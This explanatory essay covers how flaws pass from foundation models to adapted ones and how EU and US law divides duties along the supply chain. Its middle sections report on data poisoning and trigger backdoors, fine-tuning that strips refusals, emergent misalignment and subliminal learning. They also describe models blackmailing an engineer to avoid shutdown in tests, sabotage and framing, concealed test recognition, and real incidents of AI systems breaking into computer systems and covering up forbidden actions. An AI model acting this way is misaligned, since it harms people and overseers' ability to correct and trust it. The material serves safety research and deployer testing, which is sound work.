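Hedden and Raghavan argue that scarcity also protects job applicants. If the first firm hires the candidate at the top of a shared list, the next firm has to hire someone else, so an applicant rejected by one firm can still get a job at another. With a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not firms share an algorithm.

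Their argument shows that the example of the three employers rests on an assumption. If the employers decide independently, only 8 people in 1,000 have no offer, so up to 992 could find work, compared with 800 under the shared model. The comparison therefore assumes that the employers would create as many as 192 extra jobs if they stopped sharing a model. If they have 800 jobs between them either way, 200 people will miss out whether or not they share a model.

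The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who worked on the 2022 paper, sees the harm as arising earlier in the process. As Hedden and Raghavan present her view, an applicant has a chance at a job only if a person considers the application, so software that screens out the same résumés everywhere denies some people any chance. Those people could reasonably object if a cheap alternative existed, such as having each firm make some of its selections at random.

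Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the title when the season began. They accept that an interview can provide practice or encouragement, but think it is worth little compared with the job. The comparison works for applicants who know what the software rewards and have time to improve. It is less convincing when a model misjudges someone for reasons nobody can explain, because a team can at least see its results in the league table.

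Sharing an algorithm might also change who misses out. Without any information about the algorithms, a given group is equally likely to be shut out whether firms share one or use many. One algorithm seems much more likely to be biased against a group than 90 algorithms are to share the same bias, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can lose under varied algorithms without coming last on any list. If 90 firms have 90 different favourites among 100 applicants, an applicant every firm ranks second will be left without a job. Sharing is riskier if every available algorithm has an extreme bias against some group, and safer if none does. Hedden and Raghavan also think that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in a single algorithm.

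Evidence about human employers suggests that the effect of sharing one model would depend on how biased that model is. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that traced 46% of the racial bias in choosing whom to interview to 21% of firms. If all employers shared a model with little bias, those firms would choose more fairly, but if the model were as biased as those firms are, applicants would have no fairer employer to try.

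In Kim and colleagues' simulation, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. Hedden and Raghavan see an advantage in this smaller benefit, since people with more money can often apply to more places. On average, successful applicants also got jobs they liked better under the shared model, because a candidate who impressed one employer impressed them all and could choose among the offers. That average covers only people who found jobs, so it can't show whether the arrangement was better for applicants as a whole.

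Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that the defence is weaker on the quality of decisions, because many independent judgements contain more information than one. They propose combining these judgements. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, firms hired the best people when they shared a ranking based on the average of all their estimates. Separate rankings did almost as well, and a single ordinary algorithm did worse. But competing firms would have to keep making their own estimates and agree to pool them, which Hedden and Raghavan accept may not be practical.

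Hedden and Raghavan find an argument about learning the most compelling of the objections. A hiring platform that wrongly ranks a good candidate low may never show that person to employers, and so never discover its mistake. Several separate platforms would have more chances to discover it. They prove that, in a simplified model where people repeatedly choose between two options, separate groups are more likely to identify the better option in the long run. Large platforms already reduce this problem by sometimes promoting options that look worse.

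Their reassurance about exclusion applies best to jobs, and roughly to loans and college places, which are in limited supply. They leave medicine and criminal justice to later research. If every hospital's model misses the same rare disease, no other patient gets the diagnosis instead, and a patient who seeks a second opinion may unknowingly get the same opinion again. A ratio of 25 would then mean additional harm. The same would be true if every bank's fraud detector wrongly closed the same person's accounts.

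*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether developers could prevent this by training several models on the same data. That depends on the source of the mistake. If it results from random choices made during training, training again with different random choices may produce a model that gets the case right. But if the data contain nobody like the patient, all the models may get the case wrong. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up 0.1% of the population. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore ask which patients were in a model's training data as well as which company made it, though few developers disclose enough to answer.

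## Which flaws and safeguards pass to adapted models?

A hospital's own changes to a model can matter as much as the data its developer used. The Stanford group compares a flawed foundation model to a faulty car part. This comparison works well for prompting and retrieval, which leave the model's weights and any faults in them unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it might fix a fault, leave it in place or add a new one. It might also damage a safety feature that the developer built in.

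Ordinary mistakes carry over to adapted models at least partly, since models with the same architecture tend to choose the same wrong answers. The evidence is more mixed for planted flaws, refusals and bad behaviour learned during adaptation.

### Flaws planted in the training data

Pretraining data comes largely from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker adds text that teaches the model something the developer didn't intend. One form is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A backdoored model behaves normally in any test that doesn't include the trigger.

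Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models would be hard to poison, because 0.1% of 260 billion training tokens is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that far fewer poisoned documents were enough. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

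They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average prediction error per token. Pretraining reduces this error, so perplexity is low for predictable text and high for random tokens. An increase of 50 after the trigger was enough to make the text noticeably worse, and in the successful attacks the increase exceeded 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the extra clean text did not weaken their effect.

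If the same pattern holds for the leading models, their size does not protect them. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 200 times as many weights as the largest model in the study, and producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour. A backdoor that made an agent leak files under particular conditions might need many more examples.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survived realistic post-training or a customer's later fine-tuning, which is the main gap for deployers. They describe earlier results as inconclusive. A 2024 study found that gibberish backdoors survived two common kinds of post-training, but only in models of up to 7 billion weights. Another found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but its researchers had inserted them after pretraining.

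One of the team's own experiments suggests that further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. They continued the pretraining of an open model with 6.9 billion weights, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and then trained it for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text. A deployer like Cursor, which continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining on a large dataset, might therefore weaken a backdoor without knowing it was there. A hospital that trains a small LoRA correction on old notes probably shouldn't count on the same effect.

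### Safeguards that weaken during adaptation

During post-training, developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo some of that work. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples could make a model somewhat more willing to answer requests it had previously refused, even when users did not intend this.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the data used to fine-tune an open Llama model. The resulting model still refused harmful requests in ordinary tests but complied when the trigger from the poisoned data was present. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API, so a developer can keep a model's weights private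 and still sell a service that lets customers weaken the model's safeguards. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and OpenAI has since closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers.

A deployer that buys outside training data therefore takes on supply-chain risks of its own. A hospital may trust the model's developer completely and still receive bad training examples from a contractor who prepared its notes.

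Safeguards can also fail when nobody changes the weights. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why older Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model was about to be shut down and had found evidence of an engineer's affair, which it could use for blackmail. The team concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. This had been enough for chat products but not for agents that used tools.

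Giving a model tools is one of the easiest ways to adapt it, and deployers do it often. In this case, it put the model in situations its safety training had not covered. The assistant's name also affected its behavior. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The team attributes this to the model falling back on what it had learned about AI behavior from fiction.

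Many deployers give an assistant their own brand name, so they should test the model under that name. The naming result comes from an older model, and Anthropic has changed its training since. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers about Claude's beliefs than about their own, and the newer Claude Opus 4.5 still did.

Some models have few safeguards to pass on. When CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop software exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. The model's limited ability reduced the danger. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. A deployer building on Kimi K3 for public use would need to add its own restrictions.

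### New flaws from narrow training

Fine-tuning can also give a model a flaw that neither the developer nor the deployer wanted. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

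In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same kind of insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not produce the hostile answers, so the code alone was not enough to cause them. One plausible explanation is that the first dataset taught the model to act like someone who secretly harms the people they are helping, and the model then acted that way on other subjects too.

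Most deployers would never choose such a dataset, but they might have one without realising it. A software company's archive may contain years of careless code, and a hospital's old notes may leave out warnings that patients needed. These archives may not have the same effect as 6,000 chosen examples, but the results from Betley and colleagues are a good reason to test a fine-tuned model on subjects outside its training data. A model fine-tuned to write notes could score well on that task and still give worse answers when a patient asks about something else.

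*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, examined how much of the new behaviour depends on the original model. The researchers recorded activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt, before the narrow fine-tuning and could use them to predict how well aligned the answers to individual questions would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations in similar directions for the training prompts and for the unrelated test questions, which may help explain how training on one subject affects answers about others.

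In one case, Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by changing the learning schedule, which controls how much training changes the model at each step. They found no schedule that clearly improved broad alignment while the model learned the narrow task equally well. If that holds more widely, deployers will have to correct the training examples rather than rely on adjusting the training settings.

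Earlier training can also change what a model learns from examples of good conduct. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained pretrained models on synthetic documents about a specification, a text that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of good conduct. Two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents described.

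A flaw can therefore be partly inherited and partly new. A deployer's own data can cause bad behaviour, but the base model affects how far that behaviour spreads and where it appears. So a deployer can't assume that training data that worked well with one base model will be safe with a new one.

### Traits that pass between related models

Developers often train one model on text that another has written. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that this may not be safe even when developers can read the text and remove anything harmful, an effect they called subliminal learning.

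*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic subliminal learning experiment. A researcher instructs one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and has it continue number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". The output contains nothing about cats. The researcher then fine-tunes a second model, the student, on these sequences. When asked about its favourite animal, the student may answer with something like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

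Cloud and colleagues used a teacher model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. A student model trained on numbers the teacher generated also gave misaligned answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations. The trait usually passed only when the teacher and student shared a base model.

A simplified version of their mathematical argument explains why the base matters. Suppose both models start with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\delta_T$. For a prompt $x$, a small change $\delta$ in the weights alters the model's output by about $J_x\delta$, where the matrix $J_x$ records how sensitive each output is to each weight. If the student learns to copy the teacher's outputs by reducing the squared difference between them, its first step is

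$$\delta_S = \eta \sum_x J_x^{\top} J_x\, \delta_T,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

$$\delta_S \cdot \delta_T = \eta \sum_x \lVert J_x\, \delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

Every term is a square, so the sum cannot be negative, and the student never moves away from the teacher's change, even if every prompt is about numbers. If the student has a different base, its sensitivities differ, so the terms are no longer squares and the sum could have either sign. The argument covers only small steps and does not guarantee that the trait will appear, but it shows that reading the training text is not enough to rule the trait out.

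Researchers have found the effect in several model families. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* lists GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, a Qwen model and, in work by Schrodi and colleagues, one of Google's Gemma models. The paper's narrower explanation, given in its title, is that the effect comes from LoRA. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on open-weight models and can't establish whether LoRA explains the GPT results. Even if the explanation is right, many deployers would still be exposed, because LoRA is the usual way to adapt a large model with limited compute.

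This matters most for popular open models such as Qwen, which have many derivatives. Suppose one company fine-tunes a Qwen model badly and uses it to write practice problems. A second company checks the problems, finds nothing wrong and trains its own Qwen derivative on them. The second model could pick up a flaw from the first, even though it wasn't built from that model. A list of the models it was built from would not show this connection, so deployers also need to know which models generated the training data.

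Distillation between unrelated models should carry less of this risk. A Kimi model trained on Claude's answers can still copy whatever is visible in them, including factual mistakes and a habit of refusing certain requests. But Cloud and colleagues' results suggest it would be less likely to pick up traits that the answers don't show. A deployer that needs synthetic data could therefore choose a teacher built on a different base model from the student, although this could make the data more expensive or break the teacher's licence.

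### What one upstream fix can do

Adapted models can inherit a base model's repairs as well as its flaws. Moonshot says that Kimi K3.1 Pro made false claims 8.3% of the time on the company's own stress test, down from 23.4% for Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A deployer that adapts the newer weights starts with that improvement, although its own fine-tuning might undo some of it.

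Moonshot also tried to limit misuse by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It compared the result with a version trained with that material, which makes the effect of the removal unusually easy to see. Moonshot designed and ran the test, which measured how often each model could exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
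| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the released model is still far better than Kimi K3 at exploiting software. This is probably because general programming ability helps with hacking, and Moonshot did not want to remove that ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes training across hundreds of fields with much more post-training computation than before. The model was also built by training Kimi K3 further, so the cuts could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned.

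For open weights, removing material from the training data is a more durable safeguard than teaching a model to refuse. An attacker would have to teach the model the missing ability instead of just stripping away a refusal to recover one it already had. The cuts also carry over to derivatives automatically. But they take the ability away from defenders too, and an attacker could instead choose DeepSeek's model, which scored higher than the released Kimi. A fix like Moonshot's would do much more good if other developers of open models made similar cuts.

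A model's conduct is harder to fix upstream, because the developer can't train the model on every situation it will meet. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in three sets of fictional dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Approximate size | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
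| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining very similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explained the ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging. In its examples, a person asks an AI what to do about a difficult situation, and the AI has no tools and nothing at stake. These examples look very different from the tests but worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size that closely resembled the tests. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader audit of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, the rate was 19%.

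Training on documents about those principles, together with fiction about AIs that behave well, also helped, cutting the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The team then put smaller Claude models through reinforcement learning, and the improvement lasted. This is good evidence that a safeguard can survive later training, but the test was fairly gentle because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour and so was unlikely to undo the earlier work. The team did not test fine-tuning that lacks this goal, as a customer's might.

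OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results for a similar approach. Documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. OpenAI calls these early results, and its model and documents differed from Anthropic's. Flaws introduced through such documents may therefore disappear with further training, but so may safeguards.

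Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, after years of work on safety training at several companies.

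The two Anthropic accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training generalise much better than the obvious one, while Lindsey warns that such efforts often fall short in practice. A better-trained base model is good for deployers, but they can't assume that its good behaviour will extend to an unusual product, because the developer may never have tested anything like it.

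### What a deployer can test and repair

Any deployer can run the same tests on a model before and after adapting it. The tests should use the product's real instructions, tools and assistant name, and include requests outside its main job. Some of them can be public tests. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions three public benchmarks for privacy violations, which would suit a hospital, and Petri, an open-source tool that automatically tests for problems such as deception and flattery.

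A small number of tests can miss a change. If a model misbehaves in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent tests is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A clean result therefore suggests a failure rate below roughly 1%, but only for situations like those in the tests. Comparing two versions takes more tests. If fine-tuning raised the rate from 1% to 3%, the hospital would expect 3 failures before and 9 after in 300 tests, a gap that could be due to luck. With 1,000 tests it would expect 10 and 30, a gap much less likely to be due to luck.

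Reading a model's written reasoning can help explain a failure, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

A deployer with the weights can examine the model's internal activations instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. On a benchmark,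 AI agents with these descriptions were better than agents without them at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions for popular open models. A hospital could use these on its base model, though it might need to retrain them for a heavily modified derivative. The hospital should treat the descriptions as leads to check, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the descriptions to be true.

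The available repairs depend on where the flaw came from.

| Problem | What any deployer can do | What a deployer with the weights can add |
|---|---|---|
| Its own fine-tuning weakened a safeguard or created a flaw | Return to the base model while the supplier still offers it, then train again on better examples | Remove the LoRA correction and keep using the original |
| Training data from a related model passed on a trait | Replace the data, preferably with data from a model with a different base | Compare activations before and after training |
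| The base model behaves badly with certain tools or instructions | Change the instructions, remove a tool or switch models | Train the model further on those situations |
| The base model has an unknown backdoor | Limit what the model can do without approval | Continue training on clean data, which may weaken it |

LoRA makes an adaptation unusually simple to undo. The adapted matrix is $W + BA$, so deleting $BA$ restores the original $W$ exactly if the deployer stored $W$ and $BA$ separately. After full fine-tuning, a deployer needs a saved copy of the original model to go back.

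Further training is becoming easier to automate. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had trained models to improve on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, and had found a fix for all ten without reducing the models' other abilities. A deployer with open weights and enough computing power could try something similar, but it should keep some tests out of the process. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases close to a test raised the score without improving behaviour on separate audits.

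Backdoors in a base model are the hardest flaw for a deployer to deal with, because it can't test every possible trigger and usually can't inspect the pretraining data. The hospital can still reduce the harm from a triggered failure by not letting the note-writing model send prescriptions and by keeping its dose filter and the clinicians' signatures. Those precautions also help with flaws that don't involve an attacker, and they stay in place when the hospital changes models.

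## How does the law divide duties along the chain?

A dose filter and a clinician's signature make a faulty model less dangerous, but they don't settle who is responsible when a wrong dose gets through. Suppose the invented hospital bought its note-taking tool from a software company, which built it on a large developer's model. The developer, which knows how it trained the model, may not know that hospitals use it. The software company knows its customers but can't see the training data, and the patient may never have heard of either company.

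*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon". A company usually knows its own suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but little beyond that. In one of the paper's examples, universities buy exam-monitoring software from a company that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. If the recognition works badly for some groups, so will the monitoring software. A wrongly flagged student would complain to the university, which could question the software company. But that company can't inspect Amazon's model, and Amazon may not know that its service is being used to help decide who has cheated.

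Any law based on risk assessment faces a serious problem, because a good assessment requires knowing both how the developer made the model and how people use it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no single company knows enough about both. They criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act because a customer that put a system to a new use could become responsible for how somebody else had trained it, a duty the customer could only pretend to meet.

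*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. That seems right, but it is hard to apply when a fault comes from the way the companies' parts combine. If the model writes "5" and leaves the unit for the next field, but the software company's template omits that field, the note would be dangerous even though each part could pass its own tests.

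### Contracts and liability

Large AI suppliers usually offer small customers a standard contract that they can't negotiate. Cobbe and colleagues found that suppliers use these contracts to disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services, while keeping the right to change or withdraw them. Suppose the software company pays the developer €50,000 a year, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If a fault in the model costs patients €2 million, the software company can recover only €50,000 from the developer, even if the developer was entirely to blame. If the software company then goes bankrupt, patients may get very little compensation.

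European data protection law has a similar mismatch between responsibility and control. The customer is probably the "controller", which has the main legal responsibility, and the AI supplier is probably a "processor", which follows the customer's instructions. Yet the supplier often has far more say over how the service works. The EU's highest court gives more weight to the facts than to the contract when deciding who holds which role, but someone has to sue or investigate first.

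One alternative is strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Some have already argued for it because blame is hard to assign among many contributors, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but can claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. Companies can't remove that right through a contract between themselves. The patient could therefore probably claim from the model's developer too, though the €50,000 limit might still affect how the two companies divided the compensation.

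### What the AI Act requires of developers

The AI Act uses "deployer" more narrowly than the industry does, to mean an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. A company like Cursor, which adapts models and sells the result, is therefore a "provider" under the Act.

| Organisation | Role under the Act | Examples of its duties |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Document the model and publish a summary of its training data |
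| A software company that sells a tool built on the model | Provider of an AI system | Make a chatbot tell people that they are talking to an AI |
| A hospital that buys the tool | Deployer | Tell people when certain systems, such as emotion recognition, analyse them |
| A hospital that builds its own tool | Provider and deployer of an AI system | Both of the system duties above, where they apply |

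Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. It must also have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The duty most useful to a software company is to provide separate documentation for businesses that build on the model. According to the European Commission, this must cover the model's intended tasks and technical requirements, where its training data came from, and how the developer selected that data. Developers' low scores on Stanford's transparency index suggest that they publish little of this voluntarily.

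Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. They must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, 100 times the rule of thumb for a general-purpose model. A common estimate of training computation is

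$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training starts. The developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission's guidelines for developers do not let it argue that safeguards have made the risk acceptable (European Commission, 2025). A model with good safeguards stays in the group, which is sensible because later fine-tuning can remove the safeguards. The developer can still count them towards its duty to reduce risk. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold.

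Developers of open models don't have to prepare the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. They still need a copyright policy and a training data summary, and the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a licence that charges for commercial use also ends the exemption, because this counts as making money from the model. The newer Chinese licences that require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement might therefore not qualify.

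### Applying the one-third test

Whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only above a third of the original's training computation. Suppose the developer trained the original on 15 trillion tokens. In the estimate above, $N$ is the same for the original training and the modification, so it cancels out:

$$\frac{C_\text{modification}}{C_\text{original}} \approx \frac{D_\text{modification}}{D_\text{original}}.$$

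The threshold of one third is then 5 trillion tokens. If the hospital fine-tunes on 30,000 notes of 2,000 tokens each, three times over, it processes 180 million tokens, which takes 0.0012% of the original computation. It could repeat the job almost 28,000 times before reaching the threshold.

At the other extreme, Cursor's training of Composer 2.5 used, by the company's own figures, 5.7 times as much computation as Moonshot's training, or 17 times the threshold. If Cursor offered Composer 2.5 in the EU, it would almost certainly be the provider of a new model, even if the Commission counted computation somewhat differently. Its duties would be lighter than Moonshot's, because it would have to document only its changes and new training data.

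A company that doesn't know how much computation the original model took, and can't estimate it, has to use a substitute threshold. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives this as a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for others. For a model without systemic risk that uses 32 billion weights per token, the threshold is about 174 billion training tokens, compared with 5 trillion in the example. A customer can therefore become a provider after much less training if the developer doesn't disclose how much computation it used.

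The one-third test also treats the same work differently depending on who does it. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the test never applies to the original developer, whose later training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. If Moonshot had done Cursor's training itself, it would have had to update its existing documents and risk assessments, but the law would not have treated the result as a new model.

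A bigger weakness is that computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Training on the 6,000 examples that made GPT-4o hostile fell far below the one-third threshold, as does the training that strips safeguards from open models, which takes little compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the legal question as whether the model has changed significantly, judged case by case, with the one-third figure creating a presumption. Under that reading, the Commission could act against a small but dangerous change. However, the figure is closer to a fixed line in the Commission's own FAQ, and most companies will probably plan around it.

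### Enforcement in December 2026

In June 2026, EU member states gave final approval to the Digital Omnibus, a package that amended the Act. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, it delays some requirements, simplifies others for smaller organisations and bans more harmful uses. 高 (2026) gives most of the new dates in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

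| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties; rules on telling people about AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on the output of older generators; ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
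| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

The Commission can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office began on 24 August with formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies, so he has direct experience of these requests but also an interest in clients taking them seriously.

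The AI Office has also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report missing documentation or weak security. This partly addresses the accountability horizon, because a software company that gets no useful answer from its supplier can now ask a regulator to demand one. A small company may still hesitate to report a supplier that can close its account.

Enforcement may be slow. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post. Draft rules would give the AI Office more time to impose fines. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year time limit, up to a maximum of ten years,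 according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

### California, New York and Washington

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble it, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws focus on developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Their main duties fall on those developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

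| | EU rules for models with systemic risk | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main publication | Training data summary | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

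Xu and colleagues note that the European and Californian disclosure rules have different recipients and purposes. A European software company is entitled to documents that help it build on a model. California's law focuses more on informing the public and the state about how a developer manages catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A wrong dose in one patient's notes would fall far short of a catastrophic risk. The penalties are also small for the largest developers. Based on its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

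US federal policy has worked mostly through executive orders, government contracts and export controls. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't override those laws itself, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, but it gives developers some reason to doubt that they will last. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, by contrast, was about the developer's own restrictions, which the Pentagon considered too strict.

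Federal consumer law already applies to companies that build on models. Qian and colleagues cite the Federal Trade Commission's case against DoNotPay, which had marketed itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". The commission could challenge this as a false product claim without a rule specific to AI.

### When a rule for one company costs another

Companies adjust their prices and effort when the law changes, so the company that has to follow a rule may not be the one that pays for it. Qian and colleagues show how this can happen in a model with one developer, two competing deployers and their customers. The rules they study concern competition, but the same reasoning applies to safety rules.

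The developer moves first and sets one price for fine-tuning and another for inference. Each deployer then chooses how much data $V$ to use for fine-tuning, which raises its product's quality $q$ by the same amount, and sets a price $p$. Deployer $i$, competing with deployer $j$, sells

$$d_i = 1 - p_i + q_i - \theta_p(p_i - p_j) + \theta_q(q_i - q_j).$$

Customers readily switch to a cheaper product when $\theta_p$ is high and to a better one when $\theta_q$ is high. A rule against hidden fees would raise $\theta_p$, and one against exaggerated claims would raise $\theta_q$. Fine-tuning costs the developer $c_F V^2$ for computation and the deployer $c_V V^2$ for data preparation.

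The table shows the solutions to these equations for two invented cases, both with a base model of zero quality. In the first, $\theta_p$ rises from 0.5 to 1, with $\theta_q = 1$, $c_F = 0.1$ and $c_V = 0.82$. In the second, $\theta_q$ rises from 0.5 to 1, with $\theta_p = 1$ and both costs equal to 1.

| Change in | Stronger price competition, low costs | Stronger quality competition, higher costs |
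|---|---|---|
| Data used for fine-tuning | −17% | +17% |
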